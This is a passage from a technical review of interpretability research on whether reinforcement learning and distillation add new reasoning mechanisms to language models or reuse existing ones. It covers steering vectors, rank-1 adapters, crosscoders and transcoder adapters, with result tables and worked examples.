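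The untrained scores may also understate what the models can do, because the reward required a correct answer inside a box, and base models often fail to produce one whether or not they can solve the problem. Without training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.8% here on 500 MATH problems but 27.8% on MATH500 in the October hybrid experiments. Full RL raised its score here to 27.4%, so the whole measured gain for this model could come from learning to finish a solution and box the answer. The same explanation probably covers part of the gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it leaves more unexplained, since Zhu and colleagues measured that model at 27.5% before steering and the trained vectors brought it to 51.4%.

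The team also looked for the tokens closest to each vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 17 these included "correctness", "precision" and "confirmation", and the researchers suggest that the middle layers check each step. This is a guess based on those words, and the researchers point out that the method doesn't account for what later layers do with the vector.

### The opening word

In a follow-up study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a vector at one layer at a time, for every layer, and averaged accuracy over six mathematics tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14.3% before training and 43.8% after full RL. Training vectors at all layers together raised the score to 42.9%, and training a single vector at layer 16 raised it to 40.1%, which is 87% of the gain from full RL.

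The vector at the last layer scored lower, at 29.4%, but it is the easiest to understand. No later layer processes it, so it only adds a fixed amount to the score of each token. It raised the score of "To" the most. Across 1,000 problems, the largest change in probability was also for "To", as the first word of the answer. The researchers then appended "To" to each prompt for the untrained model, and accuracy rose by 10–11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain.

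Adding a fixed amount to a token's score can have an effect mainly at the start of a response, because it changes the token's probability most where the token is already fairly likely. Suppose the vector adds 2 to the score of "To", which multiplies its odds by e² ≈ 7.4. If "To" had a 20% chance of being the first word, its chance rises to about 65%. In the middle of an equation, where its chance was 0.01%, it rises only to about 0.07%.

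In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the word was "Step", and the last-layer vector recovered only about a fifth of the gap. When the model always chose its most probable token, the plain word "Step" beat the vector, probably because the vector keeps shifting the scores for the rest of the response, where this does harm.

Two groups found much the same effect in different ways. Wang and colleagues searched directly for good openings and found "Okay" for Olmo-3-7B, while this team trained a vector on reward and then found out what it did. An opening such as "To" commits the model to a worked solution. It is neither a check nor a change of plan, and the model doesn't have to choose when to use it, because it always comes at the start of the response.

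The vector at the second-to-last layer produced a larger gain than the one at the last layer, and it acted mostly through the feed-forward part of the final layer. It also promoted "To", line breaks, markers that open a comment in Python, and words like "calculations" in place of "solution". The researchers suggest that it may make the model less likely to end too early. None of these effects is backtracking either, although vectors in the middle layers worked better and remain harder to interpret.

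Part of the gain has even less to do with reasoning. The 14.3% for untrained Qwen comes from sampling, where the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. It scored 24.8% when it always took the most probable token. Removing the randomness therefore produces more than a third of the 29.5-point gain from full RL, without any training. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the share is about two thirds. It scored 11.7% with sampling, 21.5% without, and 26.4% after RL with sampling. A vector could recover a good part of these gaps by making the most probable tokens even more probable.

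### Moving trained vectors between related models

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* also tests whether the vectors transfer between models. The team trained a full set of vectors in one model and added them to a related model with the same architecture (the base version, the instruction-tuned version, or a version with extra mathematical pretraining). In this table, 1 means that the transferred vectors helped as much as the receiving model's own vectors, and 0 means that they did not help.

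| Vectors trained in | Added to base | Added to instruct | Added to math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B math | 0.32 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B math | 0.74 | −0.34 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 1.00 | 0.74 | n/a |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 0.28 | 1.00 | n/a |

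The average across the twelve Qwen transfers is 0.35, which suggests that later training preserves the directions partly, rather than largely as the researchers infer. The one negative value looks worse than it is, because the 7-billion-parameter instruct model gained only about 3 points from its own vectors (from 35.8% to 38.9%) and lost about 1 point with the borrowed ones.

The Llama result is less reliable. To get 0.74, the team gave the instruct model the same prompt template as the base model. That template suited it badly, and it scored 3.3% without vectors. The base model's vectors raised this to 17.0%. With the template from the main experiments, the instruct model started at 11.8%, and the same vectors left it at 11.7%. Transfer from the instruct model to the base model also disappeared. The vectors that transferred between the two Llama models may have largely helped them handle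 one prompt format.

The successful transfers within Qwen are still some evidence for reuse. A vector trained in the base model can only work in the instruct version if later layers in both process it similarly, and they most likely inherited that similarity from shared pretraining. But although the models that received the vectors became more accurate, nobody counted how often they backtracked.

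### Copying a teacher

By September 2026 the approach covered more models and subjects. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, worked with five models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science, code and instruction following. They did not train their vectors on reward. They first trained a copy of each model with RL, then froze the original and adjusted its vectors to match the copy's next-token probabilities. In one version the steered student writes the text, and training minimizes

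$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\delta}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\delta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

which is zero when student and teacher agree everywhere. In the other version the teacher writes the text. In Qwen3-4B, the team put one vector at each of 16 layers, for 40,960 numbers in all, or about a hundred-thousandth of the model. One fixed vector per layer recovered over 85% of the RL gain on most tasks.

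All five models had already been trained to reason, so none was strictly a base model. Two were distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, which had learned to reason at length. The other three were Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode switched off, so RL may partly have restored behavior from earlier reasoning training. The 85% figure therefore shows that a further round of RL compresses well, but it is weak evidence about what the first round adds to a model fresh from pretraining.

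When the teacher was a model not trained by RL, performance dropped substantially, and in some settings training collapsed. The hybrid experiments showed the same contrast, with steering recovering far more of the gap for RL-trained models than for distilled ones. But Cai, Cao and colleagues attribute the drop to the distance between the teacher's writing and the student's. When the two wrote similarly, fixed vectors, LoRA and full training performed about equally well. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains a small correction to each weight matrix, and the correction's effect depends on the input. As the distance grew, full training performed best, followed by LoRA and then fixed vectors. The default RL teachers were trained from the students themselves, so their writing was bound to be similar. The experiments therefore don't separate the effect of RL from the effect of similar writing.

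There is also reason to expect RL updates to be small regardless of what the model could do beforehand. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shrank LoRA to 13 trained parameters that control corrections throughout Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On GSM8K, RL with these 13 parameters raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on solutions reached only 83%. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95% and supervised training 84%.

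Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of information in the training signal. In RL, the model learns only whether each answer was right, which is at most one bit per answer, or 4 bits for the four answers it wrote to each problem. A written solution contains far more information, and in supervised training the model can't distinguish the method from the incidental wording, so it has to fit both, and 13 numbers are too few for that. If they are right, the size of an update depends on how much the model has to absorb in training, and a small RL update is weaker evidence of prior ability than it seems.

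The 15-point jump also depends on how it is measured. In the paper's broader set of tests, which takes its untrained scores from earlier work, the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K and the 13-number version scored 91.8%. The gain was larger on the harder problems in MATH500, where training 13 numbers raised accuracy from 64.6% to 74.6%. Full RL reached 78.2%.

### Late layers and learning when to act

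When Cai, Cao and colleagues steered one layer at a time with fixed vectors, those in the early and middle layers did well, but those near the output stopped improving early in training. LoRA and full training of the same late layers still worked. The training signal reaching the late vectors was about as strong as in other layers, so a weak signal was not the cause.

The team then let the size of the push depend on the token:

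$$h' = h + B\,\sigma(A h)$$

In the simplest case, A is a single row of numbers multiplied by the current activation h, σ turns the result into a strength between 0 and 1, and B is the direction to add. If Ah is large after a doubtful step and very negative elsewhere, the model adds B at nearly full strength after that step and at almost zero strength at other tokens. This change improved results at all four late layers the team tried. A version with the same number of parameters but a constant strength did not help, so the benefit came from varying the strength. In late layers the learned strengths clustered near 0 and 1, while in earlier layers they spread over the whole range.

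From about layer 26 onward, the tokens these vectors promoted most included "Wait", "But", "perhaps" and "Alternatively". Vectors from earlier layers promoted a jumble of word fragments, yet they produced better answers. Promoting "Wait" at every token evidently doesn't help much. It has to be promoted at the right tokens, and a fixed vector at a late layer can't select them.

This is some of the better evidence that timing matters, because it comes from varying the push while holding its direction fixed in form. But a fixed vector in an earlier layer recovers most of the gain with no timing of its own. The timing must then come from the frozen layers above it, which turn one constant push into different changes at different tokens. In these models, RL could make an existing rule for when to reconsider easier to trigger, without having to build a new one.

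That is a modest form of the timing hypothesis, and it may apply only to models that already reason. The distilled models learned when to write "Wait" from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so their frozen layers would contain whatever rule they learned. Llama-3.1-8B did not backtrack when Ward, Lin and colleagues steered it, so it may have no such rule to trigger. Repeating the comparison of fixed and variable pushes on a base model would show whether pretraining supplies the rule.

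### Is there only one direction?

If RL reuses a particular direction, one might expect no other direction to have the same effect. The two groups tested this and seem to disagree.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained replacement vectors at layers 14 and 15 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where single vectors had worked well, and required them to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the original. The replacements scored lower, and each additional one did worse than the one before. The researchers took this as evidence that unrelated directions at a layer are not interchangeable. Cai, Cao and colleagues trained a series of vectors in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, each orthogonal to all earlier ones at every steered layer, and tested each alone on science questions. The first scored 67.5% and the eighth scored 62.0%. The team concluded that the first direction is the best but not the only one that works.

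Both teams found that the first direction worked best and later ones did worse, so their results are closer than their conclusions. They differ on how steep the decline is. The share of the gain that the eighth direction keeps depends on the unsteered model's score. It would keep 56% of the gain (7 of 12.5 points) if that score was 55%, and 85% if it was 30%.

Differences in design also made replacement easier in the second study. It steered many layers at once, so a vector at layer 5 could produce, by layer 6, roughly the shift that the rules forbade at layer 6 itself. The first study steered a single layer, so its vector could not get around the rules this way. A teacher's probabilities at every token also give much more guidance than a reward at the end, which makes it easier to find a second-best solution. The models also differed, since one had already learned to reason at length.

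Orthogonal directions can have the same effect on a model. For example, if later layers respond only to the sum of two entries of the residual stream, adding (1, 0) to those entries has the same effect as adding (0, 1), though the two vectors are orthogonal. Something similar happened across layers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the change made by a vector at an early layer reached a later layer, it was nearly orthogonal to the vector trained there. Yet vectors at all layers except the last shifted the final activations in similar ways, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75.

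So even when a trained vector works, we cannot conclude that full RL used the same direction. A theorem on non-identifiability makes this limit more general. Still, training tends to find the same solution first. Cai, Cao and colleagues obtained similar vectors whether the teacher was trained with full RL or with LoRA, and whether the text was written by the student or the teacher.

The trained vectors lay mostly outside the dimensions along which the frozen model's activations varied most. The top 10% of those dimensions contained only 1–2% of the vectors' squared length, compared with about 10% for a random vector. Confining the vectors to the top 30% failed to recover the gain. The useful directions are therefore ones along which the model's activations normally vary little. This low variance is consistent with two explanations. The directions could carry a small signal that later layers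 are sensitive to, which would be reuse, or they could lie in a part of the space that the model hardly uses but that optimization found a way to exploit.

### A rank-1 adapter trained on R1's traces

The evidence so far suggests that small additions reproduce RL more easily than distillation. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, report a result that complicates this. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. They did this once with all its weights and once with the smallest possible LoRA, in which each weight matrix W becomes

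$$W' = W + b\,a^\top$$

For an input u, the adapter computes the number a · u, multiplies b by it, and adds the result to the output. The team placed one adapter on each of seven matrices in each of the 64 layers, 448 in total.

| Test | Before training | Rank-1 adapter | Full training | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
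| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME figure is based on only 30 problems. The adapter solved 8 more and full training solved 11 more, so a change of one problem in the adapter's gain would change the recovery by 9 percentage points.

The adapter was trained by distillation, which Venhoff and colleagues argue installs new mechanisms. The two findings can both be true. Unlike a fixed vector, each of the adapter's 448 parts responds to the input, so it can act at some tokens and not at others. Late layers needed this selectivity in the experiments with variable pushes. The adapter also has nearly ten million parameters, just under 0.03% of the model's total, which makes it much larger than the vectors and leaves room for new mechanisms.

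The adapter was also compared with a model fully trained on only 1,000 traces, whereas the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models learned from about 800,000 examples. The adapter recovered most of the gains from training on the 1,000 traces, but the researchers acknowledge that training on larger datasets may produce circuits that theirs did not.

Because each adapter computes only one number per token, the team could look at what activates it. One responded consistently to "Wait" and the punctuation around it, and a sparse autoencoder trained on all 448 numbers found a feature for "Hmm". Removing the adapters on the feed-forward matrices hurt performance far more than removing those on the attention matrices. But an adapter that responds to "Wait" may be processing a word already in the text rather than causing the model to write it. The researchers tested this by steering with the adapters' directions,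 and the results were inconclusive. Steering had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the normal size. The model then tended to write "Wait", but any large disturbance might have that effect. When Ward, Lin and colleagues added random noise to the distilled Llama model, it responded the same way to a lesser degree.

### Why a small update does not prove an old behavior

The argument from size is strongest for the 13 trained numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 26 bytes, too little to hold a method for solving word problems. So nearly all the knowledge Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses after that training was already in its frozen weights.

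The argument weakens quickly as the additions grow. The 131,000 numbers in the Llama vectors would fill about 262 kilobytes at the same precision, which is tiny compared with the model but as much as the text of a short novel. Nothing suggests that the vectors store solutions, but their size alone doesn't rule out that they contain something new.

A very small change can produce a behavior that the model did not have. In the toy model from the start, a network backtracks when a signal s, multiplied by its weight g, passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, s reaches 12 whenever an argument goes wrong, and g is 0. The network never backtracks, however much s is increased. Changing the single parameter g from 0 to 1 makes the network backtrack at every error, which the base network could not do even though it already had the signal. Adding a new signal can also take few parameters, since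 a rank-1 adapter can read a combination of activations that no part of the network had read before.

A small update therefore counts against one version of the new-direction hypothesis, in which training builds complex mechanisms from scratch. It does not show whether training put an old direction to a new use or changed when the model uses it. For example, if distillation gave Llama-3.1-8B the missing link between an existing signal and the word "Wait", a rank-1 adapter would be a natural way to supply it. The adapter's vector a would detect the signal, and its vector b would make "Wait" more likely. Researchers could reasonably call that link either a new mechanism or a minimal change to a model that already had the representation.

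## Comparing the internals of a base model and its distilled version

Small adapters show that a model can score better with only small changes, but full training may have changed something else. Researchers check by comparing the model's internals before and after training, a method called model diffing. If distillation built new directions for checking or backtracking, they should appear in the distilled model's activations but not in the base model's.

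### One dictionary for two models

The most common tool for this is the crosscoder, an extension of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models. Both models process the same text. At each token, the crosscoder takes the base model's activation h^A and the fine-tuned model's activation h^B and computes a single strength for each feature j:

$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\big(e_j^A \cdot h^A + e_j^B \cdot h^B + b_j\big)$$

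ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The crosscoder then reconstructs each model's activation from the same strengths, using a separate set of vectors for each model:

$$\hat{h}^A = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^A + b^A, \qquad \hat{h}^B = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^B + b^B$$

Training makes the reconstructions accurate while keeping few features active at once. A feature that helps to reconstruct only one of the models needs a long vector for that model and none for the other. The relative length of the two vectors therefore suggests where the feature belongs:

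$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\|d_j^B\|}{\|d_j^A\| + \|d_j^B\|}$$

A score near 0 means that only the base model has the feature, 0.5 means that the models share it equally, and a score near 1 means that only the fine-tuned model has it. If the feature's vector has length 1 in the base model and 3 in the fine-tuned model, the score is 0.75. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar score with fixed cutoffs. In effect, it classifies a feature as shared if the shorter vector is at least 80% as long as the longer one, and as specific to one model if the shorter vector is at most 20% as long.

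### Features specific to distilled models

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) and their base models. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features. The training text was half DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces and half general text. Most features had scores near 0.5, and the number of features dropped steeply toward both ends of the range.

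GPT-4o-mini then described the 100 features most specific to the distilled model. Some were active where the model pointed out a possible mistake, often around the word "wait", and others where it checked a calculation. Adding the vector of a single feature could make a distilled model produce very long reasoning about "What is 5-1?" Steering with another feature shortened the reasoning. When asked to continue the sequence 16, 32, 48, the unsteered model found 64 and then repeatedly questioned it, while the steered model checked the differences and stopped.

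This is the most direct evidence for new directions, but some of the features most specific to the base model were also active during reasoning. Baek and Tegmark argue that these features only represent the word "wait", partly because manipulating them didn't make the base model correct itself more often. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ward, Lin and colleagues also failed to make base Llama backtrack using a vector derived from base Llama, yet the same vector worked in the distilled model. A more informative test would add the base model's reflection features to the distilled Qwen models.

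Their other main reason comes from removing features. They took features that were often active on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" and had scores above 0.5, and set them to zero. The distilled model's score for the word dropped sharply, while the base model's hardly moved, so the features do affect what the distilled model writes. But the contrast between the models is partly a result of how they chose the features. A score above 0.5 means the feature has a longer vector in the distilled model, so removing it takes more out of that model.

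Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, started from the word instead. They trained a crosscoder on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, and stopped the distilled model's traces just before a "wait". For each feature, they estimated how much it contributed to the total probability M of the "wait" tokens:

$$m_j \approx f_j \left( d_j^B \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial h^B} \right)$$

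The researchers kept the 50 features that most raised the probability of "Wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. Both groups contained many features shared by the base and distilled models. Features specific to the distilled model were more common among those that lowered the probability, so distillation may have taught the model when not to write "Wait" as well as when to write it. One of these features was active on full stops at the end of the reasoning, and another on the final answer to a mathematics problem.

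When the team strengthened the features that raised the probability of "wait", the model often repeated the word, which suggests that many of these features represent the word itself more than a way of reasoning. Strengthening the features that lowered the probability had more varied effects, such as making the model return to an earlier approach or express uncertainty. Steering did not make the model noticeably better at mathematics. It solved 81 of 100 problems without steering, between 79 and 84 with three of the features, and 61 with a fourth. Its responses became longer with all four. The team steered only the distilled model, so these results don't show whether the base model could have used the same directions.

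### How a shared concept can look new

Both studies keep features sparse by penalizing the lengths of their vectors. The penalty at each token is

$$\mu \sum_j f_j \left( \|d_j^A\| + \|d_j^B\| \right)$$

where μ sets its weight. Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this penalty can make a shared concept look specific to the fine-tuned model.

The first is complete shrinkage, which happens when the base model represents a concept weakly. Let a be the strength of the concept in one model's activations and u the strength that the crosscoder assigns to it. In a simple case, the crosscoder minimizes the squared error plus the penalty:

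$$(a - u)^2 + \mu u \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = \max\left(a - \tfrac{\mu}{2},\ 0\right)$$

If μ = 1 and a concept has strength 1 in the distilled model and 0.4 in the base model, its u is 0.5 in the distilled model and 0 in the base model. Its score is then 1 instead of about 0.71, so a concept that distillation only amplified would look like one that it created.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features. Suppose the concept has a vector of length 1 in both models and is active at strength 2. Leaving out μ, one shared feature has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. A base-only feature and a fine-tuned-only feature have a combined penalty of 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1), which is also 4. The reconstruction is equally good, so training doesn't favor the shared feature.

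To see how often this happens, Minder and colleagues took each feature labeled as specific to the fine-tuned model and measured how well it explained the base model's activations. They found the multiplier β that fits best:

$$\beta_j^{A} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \left\| \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^B - h^A(x) \right\|^2$$

They then divided it by the same quantity for the fine-tuned model. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error shows which of the two problems is responsible.

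They applied the test to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version. Most of the 3,176 features that the crosscoder had labeled as specific to the chat model failed the test. Some pointed in exactly the same direction as a base-only feature. They saw similar effects in other models, including one trained with RL for reasoning.

The paper recommends replacing the length penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features on average. A shared feature takes up one place and two separate features take up two, so training favors the shared one. With BatchTopK, nearly all the features labeled as specific to the chat model passed. The two kinds of crosscoder captured the difference in behavior between the models about equally well, but BatchTopK made the scores a better guide to which features were responsible for it. With BatchTopK, the half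 of the top features with the most extreme scores closed 50% of the gap between the models' predictions at the start of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. With the length penalty, the more extreme half did no better than the rest.

Neither reasoning study guards against these problems. Baek and Tegmark published a month before the critique. Troitskii and colleagues cite the critique and advise readers to take their labels "with a grain of salt", but they used the penalty and did not check individual features. Removing a feature or steering with it shows that it affects the distilled model, but a shared feature mislabeled as new would affect the model too. So we don't know how many of the reflection features in either study are new.

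Crosscoders cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different places, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. Even a perfect crosscoder would therefore leave open whether distillation creates new directions or reuses existing ones. Suppose the base model has a direction for doubt, and distillation makes it active at some additional tokens. At those tokens, only the distilled model's activations contain the direction, so the ideal dictionary would give them a separate feature, with a vector for the distilled model and none for the base model. That feature would look new, although distillation only changed where the existing direction is active.

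### Crosscoders that compare kinds of training

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two copies of each model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, one with supervised training on solutions by a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, and the other with RL. Supervised training produced many features with scores above 0.8, and RL produced few. This held for Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen2.5-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

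The length penalty applied to both kinds of training, so it can't explain the contrast by itself. But it exaggerates existing differences in strength, and supervised training probably changed the activations more because its learning rate was 50 times as high. The result is good evidence that supervised training changed the models' internals more than RL did, and weaker evidence that the changes were new concepts.

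By contrast, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found no new features with BatchTopK. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own responses and the teacher scores every token. Before this stage, the researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base ordinary supervised training on solutions by the teacher, an RL-trained version of Qwen3-4B-Base. After this training, every feature still had a score close to 0.5. The student didn't acquire the teacher's own features either, since the teacher had 24 features scoring above 0.8 relative to the student before training and 25 afterward.

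The shared features changed in how often they were active. The team measured this by feeding different versions of the student through the same crosscoder while holding the teacher's input fixed, so any difference had to come from the student. This partly avoids the limitation that Minder and colleagues describe. In another experiment, a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter student learned from an RL-trained teacher. A feature for "Wait" became active 35% less often in the student, close to the teacher's 34% reduction relative to the original student.

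These changes in how features are used seem to affect accuracy. When the team added the feature changes from supervised training to a student that had skipped that stage, its average accuracy on three competitions rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of the student that had gone through it. The 2.7-point gain is barely statistically significant. Assigning the same changes to the wrong features lowered accuracy to 15.9%.

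Yu, Ye and colleagues point to a difference in the supervised training. Their student copied solutions from the same teacher, and on the same questions, later used for on-policy distillation, whereas the models of Shi and colleagues copied solutions from a separate, stronger model. That may explain the contrast, but the two studies also used different crosscoders. Testing the explanation would require running BatchTopK on Shi and colleagues' models. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models are more like those models because they also copied a separate, stronger model.

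BatchTopK also has a bias, toward shared features. For example, it favors a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, over a feature that reduces it by 1.0 in only one model. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that existing crosscoders, including those with BatchTopK, therefore miss small changes with large effects on behavior. They added a training term that rewards predicting the difference between the models. The resulting crosscoder found such changes in ten narrowly fine-tuned models, such as models trained to believe a false fact, but none of the ten was a reasoning model.

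Features specific to one model can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread attribute this to the dictionary's limited space, because a feature that helps only one model has to carry more information to be included. So if a crosscoder finds no new reflection feature, one may still exist.

### Modeling only the difference

Another approach is to leave the base model's computation in place and learn only what training added. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, did this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which processes each token separately. The researchers kept the distilled model's attention, put back the base model's feed-forward parts, and added an adapter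 T beside each one:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}^{\text{distilled}}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}^{\text{base}}_\ell(h'_\ell) + T_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

$$T_\ell(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each adapter has 8,192 features, or about 229,000 across 28 layers. A feature measures the input along one direction and adds a multiple of another direction to the output. Suppose its input vector is (2, 0) and its bias is −1. The input (1, 3) activates it at strength 1, so it adds its output vector multiplied by 1. The input (0, 3) gives −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the feature adds nothing.

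The researchers trained only the adapters, so that the combined model would match the distilled model's predictions and its activations at every layer. They also penalized active features. In the adapter they studied most closely, an average of only 1.4 features per layer were active at each token.

Some of the distilled model's behavior might come from its attention alone, so the team also tested the combined model without adapters. Its most likely next token differed from the distilled model's in 28.5% of cases, compared with 39.2% for the base model. Without adapters, the combined model still wrote short answers and showed little sign of reasoning. With them, the share of differing tokens fell to between 9% and 14%. Responses became as long as the distilled model's, ranging from about 4,000 tokens on MATH500 to 13,000 on AIME 2025, and the adapters typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy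 gained through distillation.

The remaining gap may come mostly from the training data. The team trained the adapters on 50,000 transcripts from QwQ-32B, while DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of its own. A similar gap remained when the team instead trained the full feed-forward layers on the same transcripts.

A language model classified 7,000 of the adapter features by the text that activated them. About 48% responded to ordinary language, such as punctuation and common words, and 37% to technical content in mathematics, science and code. Only 8.6% were directly connected to reasoning behaviors. Some of these promoted words like "Wait", some responded to particular phrases, and some detected a stage of reasoning, such as revisiting an assumption. About 3% of the feed-forward neurons in both original models were in the reasoning category.

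Hu, Ward and colleagues suggest that distillation may have added more domain knowledge than reasoning machinery. The feature count is a rough guide at best, because it weights every feature equally when a few could account for most of the change in behavior. The text that activates a feature also doesn't show what the feature does. A feature that responds to equations might help the model recall a formula or prompt it to check its work.

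### Tracing a single "Wait"

To find out how the distilled behavior arises, the team traced one example back to its causes. The model had to find the sum of all bases b > 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. After about 1,100 tokens, it had correctly found the bases 21 and 49 and their sum, 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait".

An attribution graph estimates how much each earlier part of the computation contributed to a prediction. The nodes in this graph were the input tokens, the adapter features and the possible next words. Influence could pass between them through the base model's computation, but that computation had no nodes of its own, so the graph showed only what the adapters added.

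The largest contributions came from "hesitation output features", which directly promote words such as "Wait". These features drew on very few other adapter features. Some of their input came from "template features", which are active only on the formatting tokens around the prompt. The rest came from the input tokens through the base model's computation, which suggests that the new features mostly use representations the base model already had. Earlier occurrences of words like "Wait" also made the next one more likely, as one would expect because base models tend to continue patterns in their text.

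The graph had no meaningful link from the proposed answer, 70, to "Wait", and no adapter feature for checking the answer or expressing uncertainty. The answer was correct, so there was no error to detect, but the researchers found similar graphs in the middle of solutions and after a typo in the prompt. At least in these cases, the model seems to write "Wait" without first finding a problem, because reasoning traces often contain the word at that point.

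Confidence may still play a role. Cheng and colleagues changed the probability of backtracking words by steering along a confidence direction in a larger distilled Qwen model. If the 7-billion-parameter model inherited such a direction from its base model, it wouldn't appear as an adapter feature. The penalty on active features may also have simplified the graph, because it makes an adapter less likely to learn an intermediate signal for doubt if a direct route to "Wait" predicts the word nearly as well.

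### Removing and adding the hesitation features

A graph of one prediction might not generalize, so Hu, Ward and colleagues collected all the hesitation output features and template features. They counted a feature as a hesitation output feature if "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" was among the ten tokens it promoted most. They found 4,812 hesitation output features and 811 template features. Together these 5,623 features make up about 2.5% of the adapters' features.

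The team removed them from the full set of adapters and also added them to the control model, which has the distilled model's attention but no adapters.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| All adapter features | 5.5 | 7,800 tokens |
| Without hesitation output features | 1.5 | – |
| Without both groups | 0.5 | 3,500 tokens |
| Control | near 0 | 1,200 tokens |
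| Control plus template features | 0.2 | – |
| Control plus hesitation output features | 1.5 | – |
| Control plus both groups | 8.2 | – |

As the researchers point out, removing features chosen for promoting "wait" would be expected to make the word rarer. The results of adding features are more informative. Each group had a small effect by itself, but together they raised the rate above that of the full set. The template features may signal to later layers that the model is in its reasoning mode, while the output features promote the word itself. Minder and colleagues found something similar in the chat version of Gemma, where 40% of the chat-specific features were mostly active on formatting tokens. As a control, adding or removing even 50,000 random features had less effect than adding or removing the 5,623.

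On MATH500, AMC 2023 (another mathematics competition) and GPQA Diamond, removing both groups shortened responses by more than half without changing accuracy. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%, or about two problems out of 30. Suppressing the same features in the distilled model itself also shortened its responses and slightly lowered its accuracy. Much of this model's hesitation therefore adds length without improving the answer, except perhaps on the hardest problems. This agrees with the experiments that banned reflective words, and here too the model may still revise its work using different words.

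### New computation on old representations

The hesitation circuit seems to use the base model's existing directions in a new way. In terms of the toy model, distillation raised the weight g on a signal s that the base model already supplied. This could also explain why base and distilled Llama respond differently to the vector from Ward, Lin and colleagues.

Only half of that description is a finding, however, because the adapter features are new by construction. As Hu, Ward and colleagues caution, the method assigns to them whatever the base model's feed-forward parts fail to explain. It would have produced "new" features even if distillation had only adjusted the strength of existing ones. The evidence is in what the features take as input. The text that activates a feature doesn't show whether the underlying representation was already there, so that part of the argument depends on the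 attribution graphs.

The graphs also don't explain changes in attention. The combined model uses the distilled model's attention throughout, so signals pass through parts that distillation changed before they reach the hesitation features. Some of what looks like an old representation could be new information that the altered attention gathered from earlier tokens. In the control, the changed attention alone was not enough to make the model reason at length, but the adapters might still need it to work.

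Other research gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. The survey by Hu and colleagues describes circuit analyses in which supervised training and distillation produced new attention heads that contribute to reasoning, while RL activated far fewer. Running the adapters with the base model's original attention would show how much the hesitation circuit depends on such changes. The vector that worked in distilled Llama avoids the problem because it came from an unmodified base model's activations, but nobody has yet traced the features that respond to it there.

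## Following features and weights through reinforcement learning

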